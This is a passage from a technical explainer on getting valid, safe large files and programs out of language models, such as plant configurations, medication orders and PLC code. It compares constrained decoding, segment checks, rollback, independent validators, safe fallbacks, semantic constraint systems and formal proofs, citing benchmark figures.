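The best limit on attempts depends on how soon someone needs the file. If an order must arrive within 15 minutes and a clinician needs 10 minutes to write it by hand, the software has five minutes for its attempts. Stopping as soon as an error repeats may be too early. Haiku's fourth attempts had the highest success rate, at 83%, so a fifth might have succeeded in some of the remaining 24 cases.

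Once the software reaches its limit, it must not deliver a file that failed. Some tools deliver one by default. If none of CycleGen's five programs passes its compiler check, the system returns the first one with its failure status. That is reasonable in an experiment, where the researchers want to score every result, but dangerous if a factory's software ignores the status and loads the program. The json_repair library can return an empty string when the input is badly broken, and a program that doesn't check for this might treat the empty string as an order with no medications.

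SemaPLC instead reports the task as incomplete and lists the results of its checks, which gives an engineer a starting point. In a plant, the machine can then stay in its safe state, or keep running its previous program if it still suits the job. A hospital cannot safely substitute an old medication order for a new one, so its software should send a clinician the request, the error message, and the rejected draft, which should be clearly marked as invalid.

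A failed request can block others, as the faulty flight plan did in the UK, so the software should also set it aside. Someone has to be responsible for the set-aside requests, and an alarm should sound if one waits too long. Otherwise they could go unnoticed, like the 11,000 orders in the veterans' hospital system.

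## Choosing between the methods for large artifacts

A model that rarely makes a mistake can still fail almost every time it generates a large file, so the choice of method matters much more for a long configuration than for a short message.

### One file of 50,000 tokens

Suppose a model writes a plant's configuration as a JSON file of 50,000 tokens, and each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the file invalid. If errors are independent, the length formula gives the chance of a valid file:

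0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.0067

If about 0.7% of 50,000-token files are valid, a team that generates whole files and discards the invalid ones needs an average of 148 attempts, or 7.4 million tokens, to get a valid file. One valid file in a hundred takes more than 680 attempts. Li and colleagues measured 96 tokens per second for an eight-billion-parameter model handling one request at a time. At that speed, one attempt takes almost nine minutes and 148 attempts take more than 21 hours.

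Now suppose the model writes the file in 100 segments of 500 tokens, and a validator checks each segment before the model starts the next. A segment is valid with probability 0.9999^500, or about 95%, so it needs 1.05 attempts on average. The whole file takes about 52,600 tokens, 5% more than its length, and the extra tokens take 27 seconds to generate. Larger segments add more tokens, and ten segments of 5,000 tokens would add 65%.

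A segment has to be something a validator can check separately, such as the entry for one device in a list. Ordinary software can write the brackets and commas between the entries.

The 5% covers only the text the model writes. A hosted model may also have to reprocess the earlier segments at every request, for a total of about 2.6 million input tokens for this file. *ExtractBench* by Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) lists GPT-5.5's rates per million tokens as $30 for output, $5 for input and $0.50 for input cached from an earlier request. At these rates, writing the segments costs about $1.60, and reprocessing adds between $1.30 and $13, depending on how much of that input is cached. Whole-file attempts would cost about $220.

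### When the errors are not independent

The same average error rate can produce very different results depending on how errors are spread across files. Suppose the model makes no errors in half of all configuration files and has a 2 in 10,000 chance of error per token in the other half. The first half are valid on the first attempt, but each of the others needs about 22,000 attempts on average. With segment checking, those harder files take only 10.5% more tokens than their length. Segment checking never finishes if the model writes one particular entry incorrectly every time, but it does show the engineer which entry to write by hand.

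In *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, Zhang (2026) measured how strongly failures repeated when a small model made eight attempts to translate each English sentence into a formal notation for its meaning.

| Training examples | Invalid on one attempt | No valid output in eight attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 55% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| 9,057 | 12% | 0.4% | less than 0.00001% |

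Zhang describes this with a model in which each sentence has its own failure chance. If *p* is the average failure chance and *ρ* is the correlation between two attempts at the same sentence, the share of sentences still without a valid output after *k* attempts falls roughly in proportion to:

k^(−β), where β = (1 − p) × (1/ρ − 1)

With 600 training examples, *ρ* was 0.27, so β is about 1.2. Doubling the number of attempts then divides the unsolved share by only about 2.3. If attempts were independent, going from 8 to 16 would divide it by more than 100. Zhang tested the model only up to eight attempts. Longer sentences did worse, with 18.9% of the longest quarter having no valid output, compared with 6.2% of the shortest quarter.

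### Checking during generation

A parser can also check each token as the model writes it. When a token breaks the rules, the software deletes the text back to an earlier point, and the model continues from there. This is called rollback. How many tokens this saves depends on how far back the software goes. This table gives the average number of tokens the model writes to finish the example file, again assuming independent errors.

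| Method | Tokens written | Multiple of the file's length |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole file, then start again | 7.4 million | 148 |
| Stop at the first error, then start again | 1.5 million | 29 |
| Check each segment of 500 tokens | 52,600 | 1.05 |
| Stop at the first error, return to the start of the segment | 51,300 | 1.03 |
| Stop at the first error, replace one token | 50,005 | 1.0001 |
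| Constrained decoding | 50,000 | 1 |

Replacing one token takes the least computation, but the mistake may have occurred earlier. If the model labels a pump as a valve, the error may appear only when the schema requires a field that pumps don't have. *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2026) compares a method that only moves forward with one that can return to earlier choices. The forward-only method sometimes has to pick a value that the model rates as unsuitable. Two language models used as judges found far fewer such values with the method that could go back, although one of the judges had also helped generate the output.

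Existing rollback systems return to different points. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), the software returns to the last part of a tool call that obeyed the rules, such as a single argument, because restarting the whole call would take too much computation. The system in *SemGuard* (2025) checks program code line by line, returns to the start of a faulty line, and makes that line's first token less likely so that the model does not repeat itself. If no attempt passes, it keeps the one with the highest score and continues. This is acceptable for a coding assistant, but a safety-critical generator has to stop when every attempt fails.

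Rollback alone doesn't guarantee valid output. The controller in *ATLAS-RTC* (Cruz, 2026) intervenes more strongly as the risk of an error rises, and in the reported tests it went back at most three tokens. It raised the share of valid JSON on the first attempt from 56.7% to 76.7%. The test was small, but any controller that estimates risk will sometimes estimate it wrongly.

Rollback can also be combined with a mask. Zhang proves that if the software always takes the most probable token, masked and unmasked output are identical up to the first token that the mask would block. The software can therefore generate the output without the mask, find that token and regenerate from there with the mask. This produces the same file as masking from the start, provided the model's scores are the same in both runs. The method suits short outputs that seldom fail. In the 50,000-token example, the first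 error comes after about 10,000 tokens on average, so a check at the end would discard about 40,000 tokens, and masking from the start takes less computation.

### The methods compared

| | Whole-file check | Segment check | Parsing with rollback | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the software finds an error | After 50,000 tokens | Within 500 tokens | At the token that breaks a rule | Before the model writes it |
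| Wasted tokens in the example | 7.4 million | 2,600 | 5 to 1,300 | None |
| Worst-case delay | Hundreds of attempts | One segment that always fails | A loop around the same error | Slow masks, or text that runs to the length limit |
| Memory besides the model | The file | One segment and a list of names | Saved parser states | Parser state and stored masks |
| Access to the model | Any model | Any model that can continue a text | Control over each step | Token scores, or a provider's own service |
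| Evidence for an auditor | A verdict on the delivered file | A verdict on each segment | A log of errors and rollbacks | Grammar, engine version and settings |

Whole-file checking is also less reliable when valid files are rare. Suppose the validator misses one invalid file in 1,000. Because only 0.7% of attempts are valid, about 13% of the files it accepts would be invalid. If each segment were checked separately with the same miss rate, about 0.5% of the finished files would contain an invalid segment. A final check of the complete file with a different validator could catch many of these.

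How much constrained decoding slows generation depends on the grammar. JSON schemas usually add little time, but Sullivan and Koller note that the type of parser in XGrammar-2 can take time proportional to the cube of the text's length for an arbitrary grammar. A text 100 times as long could then need a million times as much parsing. Splitting that text into 100 equal segments and restarting the parser for each would reduce this to 100 times as much. A team with an unusual format should time the engine on a full-length file.

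Memory use rarely determines which method to choose. The text of the example file takes up a few hundred kilobytes, while the model's cache of the text it has processed can take up several gigabytes. To roll back, Cruz's controller removes the end of this cache, so the model does not have to reprocess the remaining text.

An auditor will usually find a verdict on the delivered file easier to use than a mask's settings, because the verdict concerns the file that the machine will load. An auditor could also get evidence about the mask by replaying a saved file's tokens through the checker that Bhat and colleagues proved correct.

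### References and length limits

A large file has more references between distant parts. If segment 90 mentions a sensor that segment 2 defines, checking segment 90 alone cannot show whether the sensor exists. The software has to keep a list of the names defined so far and a second list of references to names not yet defined. The file is not complete until the second list is empty.

Zhang's program for checking the sentence notation keeps such lists. They become more important as models improve, because the simple errors disappear first. With 600 training examples, a context-free grammar could have caught the first error in 116 of 267 invalid outputs. With 9,057 examples, it could have done so in only 9 of 35. Most of the other first errors involved references or other connections between parts.

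Long files are also more likely to run into length limits. In *TruncProof*, Kato and Tarashima (2026) gave two small, old models only 10% more tokens than the correct answer needed. Three existing constraint engines produced valid JSON in 1% to 36% of cases, largely because the models used tokens on optional whitespace. Like the program by Collura and colleagues, TruncProof blocks tokens that would leave too little room for a valid ending, and all its outputs were valid.

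TruncProof produced more valid outputs but not more correct ones. With Gemma 2 2B, the best existing engine produced 36 valid outputs out of 100, of which 22 matched the correct answer. TruncProof produced 100 valid outputs, of which 21 matched. A receiving program would therefore have accepted 79 wrong files instead of 14. Searching through alternative continuations raised the number of matches to 58 but made generation about 20 times slower.

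Zhang's method, accepting-path decoding, also respects a limit and handles references as well:

1. Before the model starts, the software finds one complete valid output that fits within the limit.
2. At each step, it considers the tokens that the model prefers to the next token of this saved ending. If one of them also leaves room for a valid ending, it writes that token and saves the new ending.
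3. Otherwise, it writes the next token of the saved ending.

The software always has a saved ending it can use to finish, so it never needs to delete anything. Under a tight limit, an ordinary mask left 74 of 1,132 outputs incomplete, while this method completed them all. The saved ending may contain placeholders that the model did not choose. For a configuration file, a team should therefore set a generous limit and reject any output that was forced to use the saved ending.

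### Benchmarks on large schemas

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how schema size affects validity. It is a different benchmark from the one of the same name by Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic extracted data from 35 PDF documents into five schemas. The widest schema, for company financial reports, has 369 fields, and a correct answer takes about 24,400 tokens, half the length of the example file.

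None of the 42 attempts at this schema produced valid output. In 20 of them, the model left a comma before a closing bracket or brace, which strict JSON forbids, and in 19 it returned nothing usable. A mask would block the stray commas, but Ferguson and colleagues again got no valid output for this schema when they repeated the test with the providers' structured-output services, which apply masks.

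Across all five schemas, prompts alone produced 107 valid outputs out of 210, and the structured-output services produced 77. Most of the difference came from a résumé schema, for which prompting produced 26 valid outputs and the services produced none because every provider rejected it. Without that schema, the totals are 81 and 77 out of 168. The résumé schema has only 31 fields, so the number of fields is a poor guide to whether a provider will accept a schema.

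The services' effect on content varied. GPT-5.2's score on research papers, where answers average about 25,000 tokens, rose from 6% to 51%, while GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 87% to 70%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar may draw the model's attention away from the document. But a mask runs outside the model and uses none of its capacity, so its changes to the token probabilities are a more likely cause of the drop.

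These models date from 2025, and newer ones handle wide schemas better. In mid-2026, Zhang and colleagues at LlamaIndex, which sells the system that ranked first, tested 14 systems on 370 documents, 35 of which had schemas with more than 150 fields. GPT-5.5, run as an agent that could write and run code, completed all 35 and scored 90%. The score combines the share of returned values that were correct with the share of requested values that the system found. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned no output for any of the 35, and seven of the 14 systems scored below 50%.

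Long lists remain difficult even with a small schema. On documents of more than 50 pages, 84% of the values that Gemini 3.5 Flash returned were correct, but it found only 27% of the values it should have, mostly because it left out whole records. On tables with more than 1,000 rows, it scored 1.5%. A list with only 200 of its 1,000 records can still be valid, so a mask or schema check may not detect the loss. If the expected number of records is available, the software can detect missing records by counting.

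### Letting a conventional program write the file

A model can fill in a small specification that a conventional program turns into the large file. Suppose the example configuration describes 1,000 sensors at 50 tokens each. If the sensors fall into 20 groups with shared settings, and each group takes 25 tokens to describe, the model writes 500 tokens and has a 95% chance of getting the structure right on the first attempt. The specification is longer when the sensors have less in common. If every sensor needs ten tokens of its own, the specification has 10,000 tokens and the chance falls to 37%.

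*Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), developed at the automation company ABB, applies this idea to industrial control. The system takes a prose description of how part of a plant should behave. GPT-5 selects tested building blocks from a library and writes their connections and parameters in a short notation. Conventional code then converts the notation into a control diagram, lays it out and writes an XML file that engineering software can load. Developers can support another vendor's software by replacing only the converter, as long as that software has the same building blocks.

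The evaluation covered 65 sections from descriptions of ten plants, including a refinery, a steelworks and a paper mill.

| Part of the control logic | Correct |
|---|---|
| Choice of control strategy | 100% |
| Choice of building blocks | 99.6% |
| Connections for the control strategy | 98.6% |
| Alarm settings | 97.1% (168 of 173) |

The structure caused almost no trouble. The remaining errors included alarm values that did not appear in the description, and a schema would accept many such values. Koziolek and colleagues used a language model to write the plant descriptions from textbooks and diagrams because real descriptions are confidential. Control engineers reviewed the generated descriptions, but real ones may be less complete or consistent. The figures also leave out some of the connecting logic, which can take many correct forms, and nobody simulated the generated programs in this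 test.

Koziolek and colleagues estimate that the system saves 94% to 96% of the engineering time, excluding the time spent checking that the logic is right. They estimate that this check takes a median of 43 minutes per section with or without the system. Including it reduces the saving to between 63% and 72%. Both estimates depend on their assumption that building a diagram by hand takes two to three times as long as checking it.

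This division of work makes the large file easier to trust. The converter is ordinary software, so engineers can test it against its requirements. It can also create every reference itself, so none points to a missing item. A reviewer can read the short specification instead of the long file. But the converter copies any mistake in the specification, so one wrong alarm limit for a group of 50 sensors becomes 50 wrong limits. A fault in the converter can affect every file it writes.

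The specification language must also be able to express the plant's requirements. The library in the ABB test lacked direct support for some safety features, such as allowing a flow only while a tank level is within a range. The model sometimes invented logic for these features and sometimes left them out. Developers should therefore give the model a way to report that the language cannot express a requirement.

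The specification can also be a short program. In the LlamaIndex tests, the coding agents' instructions recommended writing a script to process long lists or regular tables. GPT-5.5 scored 89% when it wrote the JSON directly and 94% as a coding agent, but the cost rose from about 7 to 28 cents per page. Unlike ABB's converter, a script that the model writes for one document has no record of testing, so its output needs a full check.

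### Combining the methods in layers

A system that cannot rely on one method can use three layers. Constrained decoding prevents most structural errors, an independent validator checks the finished file, and the system switches to a safe fallback when no valid file arrives. The fallback could be to stop the machine, keep the previous configuration or have a person write the file.

| Fault | Constrained decoding | Independent validator | Safe fallback |
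|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket or wrong type | Prevents it | Catches it if the mask fails | Takes over if retries fail |
| Schema rule missing from the grammar | Misses it | Catches it | Takes over if retries fail |
| Mask switched off by mistake | No protection | Catches the invalid files | Takes over during the fault |
| Reference to an undefined item | Usually misses it | Catches it, with added rules | Takes over if retries fail |
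| Refusal, timeout or incomplete file | Cannot prevent it | Rejects an incomplete file | Takes over |
| Schema that does not match the receiving program | Misses it | Misses it if it uses the same schema | Helps only if the receiving program reports an error |
| Wrong value of the right type | Misses it | Misses it without further rules | Not triggered |

Zhang's experiments show why the validator should be independent of the program that guides generation. In the experiments, one program did both jobs, and across 18 test conditions it accepted 628 outputs that a separate checker rejected. In 534 of these cases, the two programs differed on how individual words and symbols should be written.

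Each layer also limits the harm when another fails. If the mask is off for 50 hours in a year, as in OpenAI's 2024 fault, about 0.6% of the year's files are affected. In the 50,000-token example, nearly all of those files would be invalid and the validator would reject almost every one. The sudden rise in rejections would reveal the fault. The software should then go to the fallback after a few attempts. If it kept retrying until the validator accepted a file, about 13% of the files accepted during the fault would be invalid, as in the earlier calculation.

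A fallback works only if someone has prepared it, so a team should test it by blocking the generator on purpose.

### Matching the method to the use

Engineers can nearly always wait for files they prepare offline, so the safe state matters mainly for live use. In the table, rules are "expressible" if the grammar the engine enforces can encode all of them. Every row assumes a final check by an independent validator.

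| Use | Safe state? | Rules expressible? | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Not needed | Yes | Segment checks with any model, or a mask if one is available; whole-file retries only for short files |
| Offline | Not needed | No | A small specification and a conventional generator, or segment checks with added rules; human review before use |
| Live | Yes | Yes | Constrained decoding, a few retries, then the safe state |
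| Live | Yes | No | Constrained decoding for the form, segment checks with rollback for the other rules, then the safe state |
| Live | No | Yes | Constrained decoding with a controlled length, a strict deadline, and a person or conventional system ready to take over |
| Live | No | No | A small specification and a tested generator, with the same backup; without these, the model should only draft files for a person to approve |

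## Enforcing meaning as well as form

Grammars and schemas cover only the first two of the four levels of correctness. Rules about meaning go further, for example by forbidding a program from dividing by zero. Software can enforce such rules while the model writes, or prove that the finished program obeys them, but both get harder as the rules become more complex.

### Programs that compile and still fail

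*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often valid programs for industrial controllers fail to do their job. Language models wrote Structured Text programs for 100 tasks, such as moving a workpiece from a gripper to a receiver, and a simulator ran each program with a model of the plant. In each cycle, the program reads its sensors and sets its outputs, and the simulated machines respond, which determines the next sensor readings. Varying the starting states, device speeds and outside requests gave 473 cases in all.

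Kim and colleagues adapted several systems that check programs during development and ran them all with GPT-5.5. With AutoPLC, 94 of the 100 final programs compiled. Of the 452 cases for those programs, 179 (40%) ended with a failed task, a broken safety rule or both. In 16 of these, the program completed the task but broke a safety rule. With LLM4PLC, a similar system that used a different compiler, 99 programs compiled, and 208 of 469 cases (44%) failed in one or both of these ways.

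Some faults involve timing. For example, a program commands a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, though still within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, so a compiler would not report an error.

Without a checking system, GPT-5.5 completed the task in 84% of easy cases but only 25% of hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Doubling the final deadline raised its overall success rate by just 1.3 percentage points, so most failed programs were not merely slow.

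To test the simulator, Kim and colleagues wrote 542 programs with deliberate faults, and it detected the intended fault in every one. However, they have not compared the simulated plant with real machines, so the failure rates may differ in a factory.

### Rules about types and context

Compilers already enforce some rules about meaning. A type rule, for example, forbids passing text to a function that expects a number. In TypeScript programs written by language models, about 94% of compilation errors are type errors and only 6% are purely syntactic.

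Type-constrained decoding, introduced by Mündler and colleagues in 2025, uses a type checker during sampling to allow a token only if the unfinished program could still become well-typed. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same six models in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) and found that the constraint usually made the programs worse. On one set of tasks, Qwen 2.5 32B passed all the tests 82.3% of the time without the constraint and 72.3% with it. For some weaker models, the constraint increased the number of programs that compiled but not the number that worked.

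The type checker was incomplete and did not support, for example, forward references, in which one function uses another defined later in the program. When a model started to write one, the checker blocked it and pushed the model towards text it would rarely write, and some programs were still unfinished when the time or tokens ran out. Nguyen and colleagues proved that a mask cannot make a correct answer less likely, but their proof assumes that the mask allows that answer, and here it sometimes did not.

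In a further experiment that enforced only grammar, a complete constraint increased the share of working programs by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Incomplete versions reduced the share by as much as 97%. This result matters for every method that enforces meaning, because a complete check becomes harder to build as the rules become richer.

*SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) attaches logical conditions to the rules of a grammar. For example, a context-free grammar can require some a's, then some b's, then some c's, but it cannot require equal numbers of each. SEM-CTRL adds a count for each run of letters and a condition that rejects the text if the counts differ. The same approach could enforce the rule in Verma's tests that a stated count must match the length of a list.

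The conditions can also depend on facts about the situation. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, the grammar lets the model pick up a block only if the hand is empty. A plan that picks up a block and puts it back down obeys this rule but achieves nothing, so SEM-CTRL also searches the valid plans for one that reaches the goal. With SEM-CTRL, a model with one billion parameters outperformed older reasoning models such as o4-mini.

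The search must score each plan. This is possible for a puzzle, which has a known goal, but software usually has no test for whether a medication order is right for the patient. The conditions also take expertise to write, and checking them can take exponential time in the worst case.

ChopChop (Nagy et al., 2025) lets developers program their own rules. It keeps a compact description of every program that could begin with the text so far. Developers write functions that remove the programs that break a rule, and ChopChop allows a token if at least one program remains. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026) write in *AGDECODE* that this works poorly for rules about the values of variables, because every possible value would need its own symbol. They developed AGDecode for such rules but did not test it against ChopChop.

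### Blocking a fault before the program is finished

Maghera and colleagues illustrate the problem with the beginning of a C function:

```c
void foo(int num) {
    int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
    *x = 16 / num;
```

The second line requests memory for one number and stores its address in `x`. If no memory is available, `malloc` returns a null address, and the third line then writes to an address the program must not use. The third line also divides by `num`, which could be zero. C does not define what happens in either case, so the program may crash or continue with a meaningless result.

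The function still lacks its closing brace, but nothing the model adds after these lines can remove either fault. The software therefore has to block the dangerous tokens as they come up. They would be safe if the model had first written this line:

```c
    if (x == NULL || num == 0) return;
```

The function would then stop before reaching the dangerous statement. A parser and a type checker accept both versions, so the software has to track which values are possible on each path through the program to tell them apart.

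AGDecode enforces meaning with an attribute grammar, which attaches facts to each part of a program, such as its type, its value or the variables defined so far. The rule for division, for example, requires the divisor to be nonzero. AGDecode inserts a hole for any part of the program the model has not yet written and treats the facts about it as unknowns.

Suppose a model writing in a small made-up language has produced `str foo =`, which declares a text variable. The grammar allows the hole after the equals sign to become text, a whole number, a decimal, a variable name or a sum. In this language, sums work only with numbers, and the program has not defined any variables yet, so only text would fit. If the model proposes `5`, every way of continuing gives a number or an error, so the software blocks the token.

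For a C program, each check has four steps:

1. The software adds the proposed token to the program and updates the holes.
2. It turns the grammar's rules into logical formulas, with the holes as unknowns.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether formulas can all hold at once, looks for a way to fill the holes so that no run of the program breaks a rule.
4. The software keeps the token if the solver finds one and blocks the token if the solver proves that none exists.

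One completion is enough, but it has to be safe for every input. After `16 / num;` in the unchecked function, every completion fails when `num` is zero, so the solver can prove that no safe completion exists.

### When the solver cannot answer

Maghera and colleagues prove that AGDecode is sound and complete if the solver always returns an answer. Real solvers sometimes time out or return "unknown", and the proof does not cover those cases.

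It can reject the token. Every finished program is then safe under the rules, but the mask becomes incomplete because it also blocks some good tokens. Results from Biagiola and colleagues suggest that this could badly affect the programs' quality.

The software can instead accept a token that the solver could not decide and check again later. Each check covers the whole program so far, so one success also clears all earlier undecided tokens. If a later check fails, the software has to go back, but any of the undecided tokens could have caused the fault. If the program ends without a successful check, it has no guarantee, and a safety-critical system should not use it.

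The evaluation used the second option. CodeLlama 13B, an old model, wrote C functions for 77 programming tasks at three temperatures, and the solver had five seconds for each check. The table gives the range across temperatures.

| Solver's answer | Share of checks | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Token is invalid | 39–46% | 1–2 milliseconds |
| Token is valid | 31–39% | 1.1–2.0 seconds |
| No answer | 22–25% | 5 seconds (the limit) |

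If the median times are close to the averages, each accepted token took about 2.5 to 3.3 seconds to check, which would add 40 to 55 minutes to a program of 1,000 tokens. For JSON, the fastest engines check the whole vocabulary in about a tenth of a millisecond. Maghera and colleagues call the overhead modest when the software checks only at regular points, such as the end of a statement, but consider checking at every token mostly infeasible.

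Delays depend more on what the model is writing than on the program's length. When the model has written only the letter `i` inside an array index, the solver must consider every expression that could start with `i`. Once the statement is complete, the index may be just `i`, which is easy to check. Checking at the end of each statement avoids many of the difficult checks, but if the software finds a fault, it has to go back and rewrite the whole statement, which AGDecode could not yet do.

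Maghera and colleagues report no success rate, so AGDecode's benefit is harder to judge than its drawbacks. They do show individual cases in which it worked. In one, a function began with `assert(arr);`, which stops the program if the array's address is null. AGDecode let the function read from the array, but blocked the opening bracket of `arr[` when the researchers deleted that first line. The model can recover from such a block by writing a check like `arr == NULL` instead. It is much harder to recover after the symbol `*`, because the model must then write an address that is safe to use and cannot continue if the program has none.

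AGDecode covers only part of C and has no full model of memory, so it cannot ensure that a program never reads or writes outside its own data. People write the rules by hand, and a mistake in them would weaken the guarantee without triggering an error message.

### Proof after generation

Proving a property of a finished program avoids the holes in a partial one. The prover can also take much longer, because it does not delay the generation of each token.

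The largest recent example involves software already in use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, work that had previously taken experts years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for faults by running programs on huge numbers of unusual inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

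A proof can cover all inputs up to a stated size, whereas a test can try only some of them. Claude turned existing tests into formal statements and proved them for the compiled programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the results cover 239 entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes. In these cases, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs assume a mathematical model of the RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

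OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that a typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read every line, because a program called Rocq checks the proof and rejects it if any step is invalid. Claude can therefore make mistakes in a proof without weakening the guarantee. Aviation allows the same division of work between an unqualified generator and a qualified checker.

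The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Such proofs are therefore useful for programs that receive generated files as well as for generated programs, because a program proven not to crash on any input will not crash on a malformed file. Nobody could have proved this for CrowdStrike's Falcon software, because it could read past the end of a list, but a failed attempt at a proof might have exposed the fault before the outage.

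A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A hospital program that reads a dose of 500 as 50 and keeps running still satisfies a proof that it never crashes. A proof can also cover correct behaviour if someone specifies it. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard.

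Proof is also possible for new programs written by a model. Astrogator, a system by Councilman and colleagues, checks a generated program against a formal version of the user's request that the user has already reviewed. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) reports that, in a test on 1,260 programs, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct ones and identified 92% of the incorrect ones.

Control programs were harder to verify in PLCWorld. In Agents4PLC, one of the systems Kim and colleagues adapted, a model writes formal properties from the task description, and a tool then checks whether the program satisfies them. With a limit of two minutes per attempt, 69 of the 100 tasks ended in a timeout and only 11 programs passed. Those 11 completed their tasks in 37 of 40 cases, compared with a success rate of 53% for Agents4PLC overall, and broke no safety rules. The difference in success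 rates may be partly because easier tasks are also easier to verify.

All three failures came from one program, which had to release a workpiece onto a receiver. A sensor turns on once the receiver has the workpiece. The model took the signal to mean that the receiver was ready, so its program waited for the signal before opening the gripper. The formal properties contained the same mistake, and the verification tool had no model of the plant and assumed that the sensor could turn on at any time, so the proof succeeded. In simulation, the gripper stayed closed the whole time.

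### Which properties each approach can cover

| Property | While the model writes | After the program is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Types match | Type-constrained decoding, for part of TypeScript | An ordinary compiler |
| No null address or zero divisor | AGDecode, for part of C, if the solver answers | Proof, if the specification includes both |
| No memory access outside the program's own data | Beyond AGDecode's rules | Proof, as in Anthropic's libraries |
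| Untrusted input is made safe before use | Often unclear until the program is complete | Analysis or proof of the whole program |
| The machine completes its task | Would need a model of the plant | Simulation, or proof with a model of the plant |

The specification matters even for simple faults. A proof that a program won't crash on a RISC-V processor may not rule out division by zero, because these processors return a fixed value instead of stopping.

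Checking during generation works best for faults that no later text can repair, such as the unsafe division. It works less well when later code could still supply what is missing. Livshits points out that a program that has not yet made untrusted input safe may do so further on, so a check at that point cannot tell whether the program is insecure. *Projectional Decoding* (2026) also lists the artifact's unfinished state among the open challenges for enforcing meaning during generation. Livshits sees more promise in diffusion models, which work on many parts of a program at once.

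Enforcing rules early can still save work, because the model does not continue a program that already contains an error. But for a safety case, a proof about the finished program is easier to use, because it covers the exact program that will run and an auditor can recheck it without the model or the decoding software. During generation, a team could apply grammar and type constraints that take little compute, and check values at the end of each statement if the solver is fast enough. It could then prove the remaining properties once the program is finished.

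Both approaches depend on the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in this view, but the gripper program supports it.

### The risk of false confidence

Critics of structural guarantees worry that a valid file looks more trustworthy than it is. There is strong evidence that valid output is often wrong. In Ray's tests with small models, almost nine in ten masked outputs were valid but wrong. In PLCWorld, AutoPLC's compiled programs failed in about 40% of cases. A successful proof can mislead in the same way, as it did for the gripper.

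The objection also depends on people checking valid files less carefully, which none of these results shows. Livshits argues that developers who let AI write their code tend to "accept all changes", and that a person who has to approve specifications becomes the weak point. This is plausible, but it is an observation about habits, not a measurement. A team could measure the effect by planting wrong doses in valid medication orders and counting how many its reviewers catch, with and without a label saying the file passed validation.

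The main reply to the critics is that software can check meaning only after it can read the structure. A program cannot compare a dose with the permitted maximum until it can find the dose. AGDecode's rules apply to the parts that a grammar identifies, and a simulator cannot run a program that does not parse. In PLCWorld, GPT-4o's programs passed the initial check of form and connections in only 219 of 1,419 cases. The other 1,200 never reached the simulated plant, so the test did not measure how well they would have controlled it.

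The reply is correct, but it justifies structural checks only as a first step. Of GPT-4o's 219 cases that reached the plant, 192 still went wrong, so a mask that made every program valid would probably have left most programs useless. Valid structure makes deeper checks possible, but it reduces risk further only if someone runs them.

Software could record which checks a medication order has passed instead of marking it "valid". For example, it could record that the order fits the schema, that every reference points to a defined medication and that the dose is within the permitted range. It could also record that nobody has yet compared the order with the patient's allergies, so that a clinician would know this check remains.
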